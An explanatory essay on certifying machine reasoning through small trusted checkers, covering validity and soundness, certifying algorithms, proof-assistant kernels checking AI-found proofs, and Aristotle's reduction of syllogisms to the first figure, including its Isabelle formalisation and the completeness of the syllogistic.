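# Certifying machine reasoning by checking it against a small set of trusted inference rules

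## What does it mean to certify a piece of reasoning?

Certifying a piece of reasoning means giving people grounds to accept it without having to trust whoever or whatever produced it. One old way to do this is to break the reasoning into steps so small that each one matches a pattern people have already examined and accepted. Aristotle did this for syllogisms. In 1666 Leibniz imagined a universal symbolic language in which two people who disagreed could settle the matter by calculating. *About Trust and Proof*, by Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller, traces proof checking back to that idea. Today people write proofs in formal languages and check them with programs called proof assistants, such as HOL Light, Rocq and Lean.

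AI systems now write proofs that are too long for anyone to read through. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. He released it only as Lean source code, without a paper, as Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The code runs to 17 million lines, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Their confidence rested on a few ideas from logic and computer science, most of them much older than the software.

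### Valid arguments and true premises

An argument can fail because its premises, the claims it starts from, are false, or because its conclusion does not follow from them. Logicians call an argument *valid* when the conclusion does follow, that is, when the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false (Pryor, *Vocabulary Describing Arguments*). If any premise is false, a valid argument can still have a false conclusion.

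The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with absurd premises: every toaster is a gold object, and every gold object is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. It also gives an invalid argument whose premises and conclusion were all true during John Paul II's papacy: all popes live in the Vatican, and John Paul II lives in the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a gardener might live there too. The flaw is obvious in another argument of the same form: all basketballs are round, and the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball.

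The pope example also shows that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Finding the mistake removes one reason to believe the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

Most logicians hold that an argument's validity depends only on its form, which is what remains after letters replace the words for particular things. This is why a machine can test validity. A program can reject "all A are F, X is F, so X is an A" without any information about what the letters stand for. But the program needs the form as input, and English grammar often obscures it. If Tony is a ferocious tiger, then Tony is a tiger, but a politician who is a lame duck is not a duck. Logicians therefore write arguments in artificial languages whose grammar displays the logical form. The test doesn't check whether the premises are true, so someone has to establish that by other means.

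### Rules and derivations

An *inference rule* is a pattern that permits a conclusion of one form from premises of given forms. One familiar rule permits Q from "P or Q" and "not P". Another permits Q from "if P then Q" and P. A *derivation* is a finite sequence of steps, each of which is either a premise or the result of applying an inference rule to earlier steps. Here is a short one that uses both rules:

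1. Elizabeth owns a Honda or a Saturn. (premise)
2. Elizabeth does not own a Honda. (premise)
3. If Elizabeth owns a Saturn, she pays road tax. (premise)
4. Elizabeth owns a Saturn. (from 1 and 2, by the rule for "or")
5. Elizabeth pays road tax. (from 3 and 4, by the rule for "if")

To check line 4, a reader or a program looks up lines 1 and 2 and compares their shapes with the rule. Nothing else in the derivation matters for that line. Checking a derivation a million lines long only takes more comparisons of the same kind.

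Such a check is worth as much as the rules behind it. A set of rules is *sound* if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. It is *complete* if it yields every conclusion that follows from the premises in the language concerned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* proves both properties for a standard system: an argument has a derivation there only if it is valid, and every valid argument has one. (Philosophers also call a single argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true. In the checking of proofs the word usually describes a set of rules or the system built on them.)

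Either property can hold without the other. A set containing no rules is sound, because it never leads to a false conclusion, but it is useless. A rule that permitted any conclusion from any premises would be complete, but it would permit false conclusions too. The two rules in the derivation above are sound, but they cannot handle the argument about toasters because neither covers the word "all". For certification, unsoundness is the more serious fault, because unsound rules can certify a falsehood, which leaves little reason to trust any other certificate. Incomplete rules only leave some good arguments uncertified.

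Someone still has to judge whether the rules are good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence*, a deductive system is correct only if its rules correspond to intuitively valid principles of inference, and logicians disagree about which principles those are. Intuitionists, for example, do not accept "P or not P" as a general law. Checking against fixed rules does not end that dispute, but confines it to a short list of rules that people can examine once instead of arguing over every proof.

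### Why checking can be easier than finding

In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to help factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number that had been a public challenge in cryptography. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and its two 135-digit factors. Finding them took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). A GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year, so the work was equivalent to about 1,100 processors running for all ten days.

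Checking the answer takes one multiplication. By the method children learn at school, two 135-digit numbers need 135 × 135 = 18,225 multiplications of single digits plus some adding up, which a laptop finishes in far less than a second. Anyone can make a start by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 does end in 391. The full multiplication leaves no room for doubt that these two numbers are factors, and someone who performs it needs to know nothing about Weis, Claude or the software. (Whether the factors are themselves prime is a further question with its own test.)

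For many problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines having to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the possible groups, and there are far too many to try. Searching for a proof up to a fixed length is similar. A checker goes through the lines of a candidate proof once, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed.

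Nobody has proved that the gap between solving and checking is unavoidable. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently can also be solved efficiently, and it remains open as of December 2026. Fortnow believes the answer is no. He adds that a formal answer might not settle the practical question, since a mathematically efficient method could still be too slow to use, and existing programs may work well on the cases people care about even if no efficient general method exists. The case for checking therefore rests on experience with particular problems, where checking often takes far less work than solving.

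### Provers, checkers and certificates

The savings make a division of labour possible. A *prover*, which may be a person, a program or both, searches for an answer by any means. The prover gives the answer to a *checker*, usually a much simpler program, along with a *certificate*, a record that lets the checker confirm the answer. People need to trust only the checker. For RSA-896, the factors serve as a certificate that the number is not prime.

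*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) sets out the general scheme. An ordinary program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*, and the user cannot tell whether a bug has made *y* wrong. A certifying program also returns a certificate *w*, and a checker accepts *x*, *y* and *w* only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct output for *x*.

Their first example concerns networks, but it can be restated as a seating problem. A host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two guests who have quarrelled share a table. An ordinary program would answer only yes or no. A certifying program that answers yes also supplies a seating plan, and the checker confirms that every pair who have quarrelled are at different tables. If the answer is no, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of guests, in which each has quarrelled with the next and the last with the first.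 Guests around the ring must alternate between tables, but because their number is odd, this puts the last guest at the same table as the first, so no seating plan can work.

The host needs only to see that such a ring rules out every plan. The prover's designer relies on the theorem that a ring exists whenever the seating is impossible, but the host does not need to know it. McConnell and colleagues insist that a simple checker is not enough, and that the user must also be able to understand easily why the certificate proves the answer.

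The certificate makes the host certain about the seating at one party. The program may still contain a bug that will spoil next week's seating, but if so the checker will reject next week's certificate. McConnell and colleagues present this as the method's practical appeal, because users can trust a result without having to settle the hard question of whether the program is correct. Two of them came to the approach after their own software for deciding whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines turned out to have a bug. By 2010 they knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, though for many problems nobody had yet found a suitable certificate.

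Proof assistants apply the same scheme to mathematics. The certificate is a fully detailed proof, and the checker is a small program called the *kernel*. Freer and Subramanian (2026) point out in their lecture notes, *Lean*, that an AI's search for a proof can be as complicated and unreliable as one likes, because confidence in the result comes from the kernel. This approach extends even to the Riemann proof. On the day it was released, Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the full proof through nanoda, a checker written independently of Lean's own kernel. Nanoda accepted it in under 28 minutes, as Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

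### The trusted base

Al Wardani and colleagues argue that machine-checked proof requires trust as well as creating it. Formal proofs are so large and detailed that only programs can check them, and programs can be wrong. Proof checkers have had errors, some of which allowed a "proof" of a contradiction.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to deserve belief. It includes the kernel, the axioms (statements the system accepts without proof), the compiler that turned the kernel's source code into a program, and the hardware that ran it. Certification is useful because the prover is not part of this base. Freer and Subramanian count about 8,000 lines of code in Lean's main kernel, few enough for a determined expert to study. Sutherland found that the main theorems in the Riemann proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

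Even a small trusted base can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers that the Lean community used on the Riemann proof, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that relying on a single program is risky. He says Lean's developers therefore recommend running a proof through several independently written checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug. People must also check that the formal statement means what they think it means, because a kernel only checks the proof against that statement.

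### Three things one might certify

The prover may be a *learned model*, a system such as Claude whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, often billions of them, that training has adjusted on large amounts of data. If a program applies written rules, as one that calculates income tax does, a programmer can find the line that produced a result and compare it with the tax code. A learned model has no such line, and Fortnow says that researchers have no real idea why networks of this kind are so powerful.

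It is important to specify what a certificate of machine reasoning certifies. It could certify that a conclusion follows from its premises, that a written argument is correct at every step, or that the process inside the machine was good reasoning. People conflate these because they tend to occur together in a careful human thinker, but one can hold without the others.

When a language model supplies a formal proof along with an explanation in English, a kernel that accepts the proof certifies that the conclusion follows from the axioms. It does not check the English, which may contain a mistake even though the conclusion is right. Similarly, a pupil might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right and follows from the rules of arithmetic, but the working is wrong, because crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is incorrect. A checker that looked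 only at the answer for 16/64 would pass the pupil's work.

A derivation can be correct even if no good reasoning produced it. A program that strings symbols together at random and sends each string to a kernel will, given enough time, hit on a flawless derivation of some theorem. The kernel will rightly accept it, though nothing in the program resembles reasoning. A more ordinary case is a pupil who copies a neighbour's perfect solution. By design, the kernel receives only the derivation, so its certificate shows that the conclusion follows, whether the derivation came from a random program, a copying pupil or a brilliant mathematician.

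Whether it matters how a machine reached its answer depends on the use. A mathematician who wants to know if a theorem is true can ignore how the machine found the proof. Someone who asks a learned model for legal or medical advice usually gets no certificate and has to rely on the process that produced the answer. A thousand proofs accepted by the kernel give some evidence about that process, but the evidence weakens the more a new question differs from the ones those proofs answered.

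## How did Aristotle reduce every valid syllogism to the first figure?

The argument about toasters and time machines needs a rule for the word "every". Aristotle gave one in *Prior Analytics* in the fourth century BC, along with rules for "no" and "some". He then showed that anyone who accepts a few of these rules must accept the rest, because the rest follow in short steps that a reader can check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic*, his logical works contain the earliest surviving formal study of logic.

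Aristotle's rules deal with syllogisms. In the narrow sense, a syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each linking two terms, such as "whale" and "mammal". His own word, *sullogismos*, covers any deduction, and he argued that all valid deductions reduce to syllogisms in the narrow sense. That is a much bolder claim than that valid narrow syllogisms reduce to the first figure, which he proved case by case.

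### Four kinds of sentence and three figures

Every premise and conclusion has one of four forms. Medieval logicians labelled them with vowels from the Latin words *affirmo* (I affirm) and *nego* (I deny).

| Label | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Every S is P | Every whale is a mammal |
| e | No S is P | No fish is a mammal |
| i | Some S is P | Some sea animal is a whale |
| o | Some S is not P | Some sea animal is not a mammal |

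An *a* sentence and the *o* sentence with the same subject and predicate are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. The same holds for *e* and *i* sentences.

A syllogism has three terms. S and P are the subject and predicate of the conclusion, and the middle term M appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Aristotle sorted syllogisms into three figures by the position of M. In the first figure, M is the subject of one premise and the predicate of the other. In the second, M is the predicate of both premises, and in the third, it is the subject of both.

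Two premises with four possible forms each make 16 pairs in every figure, or 48 in all. Aristotle found that 14 of them yield a conclusion about S and P in that order, and he rejected the other 34 with examples. Take the first-figure pair "every M is P" and "no S is M". Every man is an animal, no horse is a man, and every horse is an animal. If we replace horses with stones, both premises are still true, but no stone is an animal. The first example rules out both negative conclusions and the second rules out both affirmative ones, so premises of this form yield no conclusion about S and P in that order.

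A conclusion does follow with P as its subject and S as its predicate. If every man is an animal and no horse is a man, then some animal is not a horse. Aristotle pointed out these reversed conclusions in Book 1, chapter 7 of the Prior Analytics. Later logicians named them and added some weakened forms, which brought the traditional total to 24. The 14 are the ones Aristotle worked through figure by figure.

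### The forms he accepted without proof

Four of the 14 belong to the first figure:

- **Barbara:** every M is P, every S is M, so every S is P.
- **Celarent:** no M is P, every S is M, so no S is P.
- **Darii:** every M is P, some S is M, so some S is P.
- **Ferio:** no M is P, some S is M, so some S is not P.

The names are medieval. The argument about toasters is a case of Barbara, with "gold object" as the middle term.

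Aristotle called these four syllogisms perfect because their premises alone make it plain that the conclusion follows. He called the ten in the other figures imperfect. They are just as valid, but a reader needs extra steps to see it, and reduction supplies those steps.

Most of the steps are conversions, which swap the subject and predicate of a sentence. Aristotle allowed three:

- from "no S is P" to "no P is S";
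- from "some S is P" to "some P is S";
- from "every S is P" to "some P is S".

Converting an a sentence loses information, since "every whale is a mammal" gives only "some mammal is a whale". An o sentence can't be converted. Some animals are not men, but it doesn't follow that some men are not animals.

Aristotle proved each conversion. For the e sentence, suppose that no S is P but some P is S. Call one such thing C. Then C is both S and P, which contradicts "no S is P". The other two proofs use this result. If some S is P, then some P is S, because otherwise no P would be S, which converts to "no S is P". He argued the same way from "every S is P".

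### Camestres and Baroco, line by line

Camestres is a second-figure form: every P is M, no S is M, so no S is P. Here is Aristotle's reduction, with whales, mammals and fish in place of his letters:

1. Every whale is a mammal. (premise)
2. No fish is a mammal. (premise)
3. No mammal is a fish. (from 2, by conversion)
4. No whale is a fish. (from 3 and 1, by Celarent)
5. No fish is a whale. (from 4, by conversion)

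In line 3, "mammal" becomes the subject. It is still the predicate of line 1, so lines 3 and 1 now have the arrangement of the first figure, and Celarent applies. Aristotle remarks at this point that "the first figure has again been formed". Line 4 has the conclusion's terms in reverse order, and the last conversion swaps them.

This method fails for Baroco, another second-figure form, which infers that some S is not P from the premises that every P is M and some S is not M. The o premise does not convert, and the a premise converts only to an i sentence. That would leave two particular premises, and no valid first-figure syllogism has two particular premises. Aristotle therefore used proof *through the impossible*, now usually called indirect proof or *reductio ad absurdum*. He assumed the contradictory of the conclusion and showed that it conflicts with a premise.

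1. Every whale is a mammal. (premise)
2. Some sea animal is not a mammal. (premise)
3. Every sea animal is a whale. (assumption, the contradictory of the conclusion)
4. Every sea animal is a mammal. (from 1 and 3, by Barbara)
5. Some sea animal is not a whale. (because 4 contradicts 2, so 3 is false)

Only line 4 uses a syllogism, and it is in the first figure.

### All fourteen forms and their names

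The other reductions follow the same two patterns. In the table, "premise 1" is the premise containing P, and "premise 2" is the one containing S.

| Form | Premises and conclusion | Route to the first figure |
|---|---|---|
| **First figure** | | |
| Barbara | Every M is P; every S is M; so every S is P | Perfect |
| Celarent | No M is P; every S is M; so no S is P | Perfect |
| Darii | Every M is P; some S is M; so some S is P | Perfect |
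| Ferio | No M is P; some S is M; so some S is not P | Perfect |
| **Second figure** | | |
| Cesare | No P is M; every S is M; so no S is P | Convert premise 1; Celarent |
| Camestres | Every P is M; no S is M; so no S is P | Convert premise 2; Celarent; convert the result |
| Festino | No P is M; some S is M; so some S is not P | Convert premise 1; Ferio |
| Baroco | Every P is M; some S is not M; so some S is not P | Assume every S is P; Barbara contradicts premise 2 |
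| **Third figure** | | |
| Darapti | Every M is P; every M is S; so some S is P | Convert premise 2; Darii |
| Felapton | No M is P; every M is S; so some S is not P | Convert premise 2; Ferio |
| Disamis | Some M is P; every M is S; so some S is P | Convert premise 1; Darii; convert the result |
| Datisi | Every M is P; some M is S; so some S is P | Convert premise 2; Darii |
| Bocardo | Some M is not P; every M is S; so some S is not P | Assume every S is P; Barbara contradicts premise 1 |
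| Ferison | No M is P; some M is S; so some S is not P | Convert premise 2; Ferio |

The odd names contain the routes in code, which Read explains in *Aristotle's Theory of the Assertoric Syllogism*. The first three vowels give the forms of premise 1, premise 2 and the conclusion. The initial letter shows which first-figure form to use: B for Barbara, C for Celarent, D for Darii, F for Ferio. In the names of the imperfect forms, four other consonants stand for instructions:

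- *s* after a vowel: convert that sentence, keeping its form (e or i);
- *p* after a vowel: convert that sentence from a to i;
- *m*: swap the order of the premises;
- *c* after a vowel: use indirect proof, with the contradictory of the conclusion in place of that premise.

The remaining letters carry no instruction. In *Camestres*, the vowels a, e, e give the three sentences, and the C stands for Celarent. The *m* stands for swapping the premises, the *s* after the second vowel for converting "no fish is a mammal", and the final *s* for converting the result of Celarent. In *Baroco*, the *c* follows the o of premise 2, so the reader replaces that premise with "every S is P" and applies Barbara.

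Ten names were therefore enough to store ten proofs. Each name works as a certificate that a student can check without trusting the teacher.

### From four forms to two

In chapter 7 Aristotle showed that he could do without Darii and Ferio as starting points. They are perfect, so nobody needs a proof of them, but he gave one anyway by way of the second figure. For Darii, he assumed that the conclusion is false and applied Camestres. With the steps of Camestres written out, the proof runs:

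1. Every whale is a mammal. (premise)
2. Some sea animal is a whale. (premise)
3. No sea animal is a mammal. (assumption, the contradictory of the conclusion)
4. No mammal is a sea animal. (from 3, by conversion)
5. No whale is a sea animal. (from 4 and 1, by Celarent)
6. No sea animal is a whale. (from 5, by conversion)
7. Some sea animal is a mammal. (because 6 contradicts 2, so 3 is false)

Aristotle reduces Ferio the same way, using Cesare. The argument is not circular, because Camestres and Cesare depend on Celarent and conversion, not on Darii or Ferio.

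All 14 forms can now be derived from Barbara and Celarent. Only Baroco and Bocardo are derived from Barbara, and the other 11 forms, including Celarent itself, come from Celarent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the result to modern proofs that some axiom of a system is redundant. The reduction also leaves fewer rules to judge. A reader who doubts Darii doesn't have to examine it separately, because it can fail only if Celarent, conversion or indirect proof fails too.

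### Conversion and indirect proof need trust too

Barbara and Celarent alone cannot prove any syllogism in the second or third figure. The reductions also use conversion and indirect proof, so both belong among the trusted rules. If somebody added a bad conversion, such as one from "some animal is not a man" to "some man is not an animal", the system would certify falsehoods even though Barbara and Celarent were still sound.

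Aristotle derived the conversions of i and a sentences from the conversion of e sentences by indirect proof, so only the e conversion needs independent justification. He argued for it by picking out a particular thing, C, and reasoning about it, a method that none of the syllogistic forms covers.

Indirect proof is harder to check than the other rules. To check a use of Celarent, a checker compares three lines with a pattern. But line 3 of the Baroco proof is a temporary assumption, which is false and is neither a premise nor a consequence of earlier lines. The proof is valid only because line 5 no longer depends on that assumption. A checker must therefore track which lines depend on a temporary assumption and stop counting them as established once the assumption is dropped. Otherwise, it would accept a proof that ended at line 4 with the conclusion that every sea animal is a mammal.

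*Logics for the Relational Syllogistic* (2008) does not count indirect proof as a syllogistic rule, because a syllogistic rule leads from sentences to a sentence, whereas indirect proof takes a whole derivation as its input. Adding indirect proof generally makes a system more powerful.

A logician could derive Aristotle's 14 forms without indirect proof by accepting more of them as basic. Only Baroco and Bocardo need indirect proof when all four first-figure forms are available. If those two were also accepted as basic, the other eight could be derived by conversion, and the list of basic forms would grow from two to six. *The Syllogistic with Unity* (2011) reports that the classical syllogistic needs no indirect proof if the rules are suitable, but that some extensions of it have no set of direct rules that is both sound and complete.

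### Terms that apply to nothing

The reductions also contain an assumption that Aristotle did not list. Consider this case of Darapti:

1. Every square circle is square.
2. Every square circle is round.
3. So some round thing is square.

Modern logicians count both premises as true because they read "every S is P" as "there is no S that fails to be P". There are no square circles, so none fails to be square and none fails to be round. The conclusion is false, so Darapti is invalid on this reading.

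The faulty step is the conversion from "every S is P" to "some P is S". Applied to premise 2, it gives "some round thing is a square circle", which is false. Aristotle's proof of the conversion has the same weakness. He treated "every S is P" and "no S is P" as incompatible, but on the modern reading both are true when there is no S. The second proof of Darapti, in chapter 7, is an indirect proof using Celarent. It doesn't help either, because it ends with "every M is P" against "no M is P", which conflict only if there is an M.

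Read's *Aristotle and Łukasiewicz on Existential Import* (2015) disputes the usual repair, that Aristotle meant the syllogistic only for terms that apply to something. In his interpretation, an affirmative sentence is false if its subject applies to nothing, and the corresponding negative sentence is true. "Every square circle is round" is then false, so Darapti remains valid, and all three conversions hold as well. This interpretation requires "some S is not P" to mean "not every S is P", which is true when there is no S. Read argues that this is closer to Aristotle's own wording, "P does not belong to every S".

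Yi (2025), in *Did Aristotle have a Doctrine of Existential Import?*, argues that interpretations that attribute one of the traditional doctrines of existential import to Aristotle have serious problems, and proposes a different one. Whoever is right about Aristotle, the dispute matters for certification because the same list of rules is sound on one reading of "every" and unsound on another. Reviewers must therefore settle what the words mean before judging whether the rules are sound.

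### The syllogistic in Isabelle

Writing syllogisms in a proof assistant requires deciding whether "every S is P" is true when S is empty. In *Aristotle's Assertoric Syllogistic*, Koutsoukou-Argyraki (2019) wrote out the 14 forms in the proof assistant Isabelle. She treated each term as a set, so "every S is P" means that each member of S is a member of P. Under this modern reading, the sentence is true whenever S is empty.

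Twelve of the forms could be proved as Aristotle gave them. Darapti and Felapton needed the added assumption that the middle term is not empty, and the conversion of universal affirmative ("a") sentences needed a similar assumption about the subject. The pen-and-paper version leaves these assumptions unstated.

Wapniarski (2026), in *Syllogistic Validity and Existential Assumptions*, extended this work to all 24 traditional forms and tested whether Darapti needs the assumption that its middle term is non-empty. Without it, Isabelle's counterexample finder, Quickcheck, produced a counterexample with an empty set. Quickcheck also found counterexamples when the assumption was replaced with one that either of the other two terms was non-empty. Of the 24 forms, nine need an assumption of this kind, and they are exactly those that draw a particular conclusion from two universal premises.

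Isabelle therefore confirms that the 14 forms are valid, given the stated assumptions. It is less clear that Isabelle confirms Aristotle's further claim that they all reduce to Barbara and Celarent. Koutsoukou-Argyraki's file contains four lemmas with names such as "Baroco reduced to Barbara". That lemma's assumptions are that every P is M, some S is not M, and every S is P, and its conclusion is that some S is not P.

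The lemma states only that Baroco's conclusion follows from Baroco's premises together with the contradictory of that conclusion. Barbara does not appear in the statement. The three assumptions cannot all be true, so any conclusion would follow from them. The lemma is also weaker than Baroco itself, which Isabelle had accepted earlier in the file from the definitions alone. If someone replaced the proof's citation of Barbara with a citation of that earlier result and kept the lemma's name, Isabelle would still accept the proof.

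In the proof, Isabelle carries out the reduction as Aristotle did, deriving "every S is M" by Barbara and showing that it contradicts "some S is not M". For the forms that reduce by conversion, the reader has to look at which earlier results each proof cites to see the reduction. Cesare's proof, for instance, cites Celarent and the conversion of e sentences. Koutsoukou-Argyraki writes that the lemmas, together with the earlier proofs, demonstrate Aristotle's result. She sets out the chains of reduction in comments, which Isabelle does not check.

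A proof can cite a syllogism it does not need. The proof of Darapti cites Darii but also unfolds the definitions of the sentences, and those definitions would be enough without Darii. Readers also cannot follow the individual steps, because the proofs call automatic methods that, as Wapniarski notes, do not display their reasoning to the user.

To make Isabelle check reducibility itself, someone would have to define derivations as mathematical objects, then prove that each of the 14 forms has a derivation using only Barbara, Celarent, conversion and indirect proof. This theorem is different from "each of the 14 forms is valid" and harder to write down. Koutsoukou-Argyraki had the more modest aim of showing how well Isabelle handles simple exercises in philosophy. Still, her file is a useful small example of a result whose name implies more than its formal statement contains.

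### Why trust the first figure?

Reduction makes trust in the other syllogisms depend on the first figure, but it cannot justify trust in the first figure itself. Aristotle thought that a reader could see without proof that the first-figure syllogisms, which he called perfect, are valid. Scholars have argued since antiquity about what exactly the reader sees, as Ebert recounts in *What is a Perfect Syllogism in Aristotelian Syllogistic?* (2015).

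Günther Patzig's answer, from the 1960s, starts with Aristotle's wording. Aristotle usually stated Barbara in terms of belonging: A belongs to every B, B belongs to every C, and therefore A belongs to every C. The middle term, B, comes between A and C, and we see that A belongs to every C much as we see that a closet is in a house because it is in a room and the room is in the house. Logicians call relations that carry over in this way *transitive*.

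Transitivity explains why Barbara is evident, but not the other three. "No" is not transitive, since no Siamese is a dog and no dog is a cat, but every Siamese is a cat. For Celarent, Darii and Ferio, Patzig appealed to the order of the terms. It is easier to see that x is z's grandfather from "x is the father of y, and y is the father of z" than from "x is the father of y, and z is the son of y". Ebert objects that Barbara would then be more evident than the other three, since it would have both transitivity and the order of its terms in its favor, and Aristotle nowhere ranks it above them.

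Richard Patterson proposed a single principle for all four first-figure forms, based on Aristotle's definition of "predicated of every". Roughly, if A applies to everything that is B, and all or some of the Cs are B, then A applies to those Cs. Likewise, if A applies to nothing that is B, then it applies to none of those Cs. Ebert grants that the principle covers the four forms but thinks it loses the simplicity that made transitivity attractive.

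Ebert's own solution relies on a phrase that most commentators had passed over as clumsy. When Aristotle first states Barbara and Celarent, he says that the last term is "in the middle as in a whole", and that the middle is or is not in the first as in a whole. Worded this way, Celarent also forms a chain. If the closet is in the shed, and the shed is entirely outside the house, the closet is outside the house. For Darii and Ferio, Ebert takes the part of C that lies inside B and calls it D. Since D lies wholly inside B, the chain works for D, so the conclusion holds for some of the Cs.

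That is convincing for Barbara and Celarent. It is less convincing for Darii and Ferio because D does not appear in the premises, and Aristotle's perfect syllogisms are supposed to need nothing beyond their premises. However, chapter 7 makes these two forms dispensable.

Read distinguishes self-evidence from validity, which this debate can confuse. Perfection explains why the four forms are self-evident, but they are valid because no choice of terms makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Baroco is valid for the same reason, though few people find it obvious. Both properties matter for certification. A sound rule is safe whether or not anyone finds it obvious, but people need some way to know that it is sound, and for the most basic rules they may have little to go on except how clear the rule seems.

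Aristotle started from the first figure, which he thought people could judge most easily, but other starting points are logically possible. Given indirect proof, Barbara follows from Baroco as easily as Baroco follows from Barbara. Suppose that every M is P and every S is M, but some S is not P. Baroco then gives "some S is not M", which contradicts the premise that every S is M. Wapniarski identifies several other sets of basic forms from which all the rest follow. He also found that Isabelle's automatic search was not biased toward the first figure and proved Camestres from Cesare, and Datisi from Disamis.

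### Axioms or rules?

Scholars also disagree about what kind of system Aristotle built, and the answer affects what someone must trust to accept his proofs. In the 1950s the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz presented the syllogistic as a set of axioms. On his reading, Barbara is the single conditional sentence "if every M is P and every S is M, then every S is P." It is a truth about terms, just as "if x is greater than y, then y is less than x" is a truth about numbers.

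*The Problem of Decision*, a chapter of Łukasiewicz's treatise, lists what his system needs. It has four axioms: "every A is A", "some A is A", Barbara and Datisi. It also has a rule of substitution, which lets the user replace one term by another throughout a sentence, and a rule of detachment, which permits Q from "if P then Q" and P. Łukasiewicz added all of propositional logic, the theory of "if", "and", "or" and "not". For the invalid forms, he replaced Aristotle's examples about horses and stones with two "rejected" axioms and two rules for deriving further rejections from them.

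A law of propositional logic replaces indirect proof, so there is no need to make an assumption and later withdraw it. By this law, if A and B together imply C, then A and not-C together imply not-B. Barbara can be written as "if every P is M and every S is P, then every S is M". Applying the law gives "if every P is M and not every S is M, then not every S is P", which is Baroco.

The drawback of Łukasiewicz's reading is that it depends on propositional logic, which Aristotle never developed. In the early 1970s, John Corcoran and Timothy Smiley proposed a reading that doesn't need it. They took the syllogistic to be a system of *natural deduction*, in which rules lead from assumptions to conclusions. According to Rocha, Corcoran held that this system presupposes no other logic. On this view, Barbara is an inference step that Aristotle permits rather than a sentence he asserts.

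The wording of the *Prior Analytics* supports Corcoran and Smiley's reading. Read compares Aristotle's proof of Cesare with a modern derivation in numbered steps and finds that the Greek text could serve as a description of the derivation. The proofs of Camestres and Baroco match just as closely. Read agrees with Corcoran and Smiley that Aristotle's method of proof was natural deduction, but disagrees with them about what a syllogism is. He thinks it is a pair of premises from which something follows, rather than a conditional sentence or a piece of reasoning. Tennant (2013), in *Aristotle's Syllogistic and Core Logic*, also starts from Corcoran and Smiley's reading. Kapantais and Karamanolis (2025), in *The Aristotelian Syllogistic*, still find significant disagreement about which logical system the syllogistic is.

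Both versions certify the same 14 forms, but a sceptic would check different things in each. In Łukasiewicz's version, the sceptic checks whether four sentences are true and whether propositional logic is sound. One of the four, "some A is A", explicitly states the assumption behind Darapti, that every term applies to something. The trusted base is large, but most of it is general logic that people use and test in every other subject. In Corcoran and Smiley's version, the sceptic checks a few rules made for the four kinds of syllogistic sentence, plus the bookkeeping of temporary assumptions. That base is much smaller, but the assumption that terms are non-empty is easier to miss because it is implicit in a rule of conversion.

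Axioms cannot replace rules entirely. Łukasiewicz stated Barbara as an axiom, but he still needed the rule of detachment to derive a conclusion from that axiom and two premises.

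## Can a small set of rules cover all valid reasoning?

Aristotle's rules cover every valid argument that his four kinds of sentence can express. Corcoran in 1972 and Smiley in 1973 each proved that this holds for any number of premises in a modern reconstruction of the syllogistic. Smiley's version needs only five rules, which Tennant lists: Barbara, Celarent, the conversion of "no F is G" to "no G is F", the conversion of "every F is G" to "some G is F", and indirect proof.

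A completeness proof has to show that any conclusion the rules can't derive doesn't follow from the premises. One way is to describe a small imaginary world where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, the rules can't derive "every sea animal is a mammal" from "every whale is a mammal" and "some sea animal is a whale". The imaginary world starts with one object for each noun, labelled with that noun and with every noun that a derivable "every" sentence attaches to it. This gives three objects, labelled "whale, mammal", "mammal" and "sea animal". Each derivable "some" sentence then adds an object with the labels of both its nouns, so "some sea animal is a whale" adds one labelled "sea animal, whale, mammal". Both premises are true in this world, but the conclusion is false because one object is labelled only "sea animal".

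In general, the recipe starts from the premises and the contradictory of the conclusion. It fails only if the labels clash with one of those sentences, for example if an object is labeled both a fish and a mammal although no fish is a mammal. Tracing the clash back through the labels gives a derivation of a contradiction, and indirect proof then yields the conclusion. So either the recipe builds a world where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow, or the rules can derive the conclusion.

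Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle thought his syllogistic covered all valid reasoning. Gisela Striker and Robin Smith believe he meant it when he claimed that it did. Corcoran replies in *A Bibliography* that Aristotle meant the syllogistic as a simplified example, since someone of his intelligence would not have missed such obvious gaps.

### The head of a horse

The syllogistic cannot validate some clearly valid arguments, such as "every horse is an animal, so every head of a horse is a head of an animal". It treats "head of a horse" as a single term with no internal structure, so the argument has the form "every A is B, so every C is D". The invalid argument "every horse is an animal, so every fish is a bird" has the same form.

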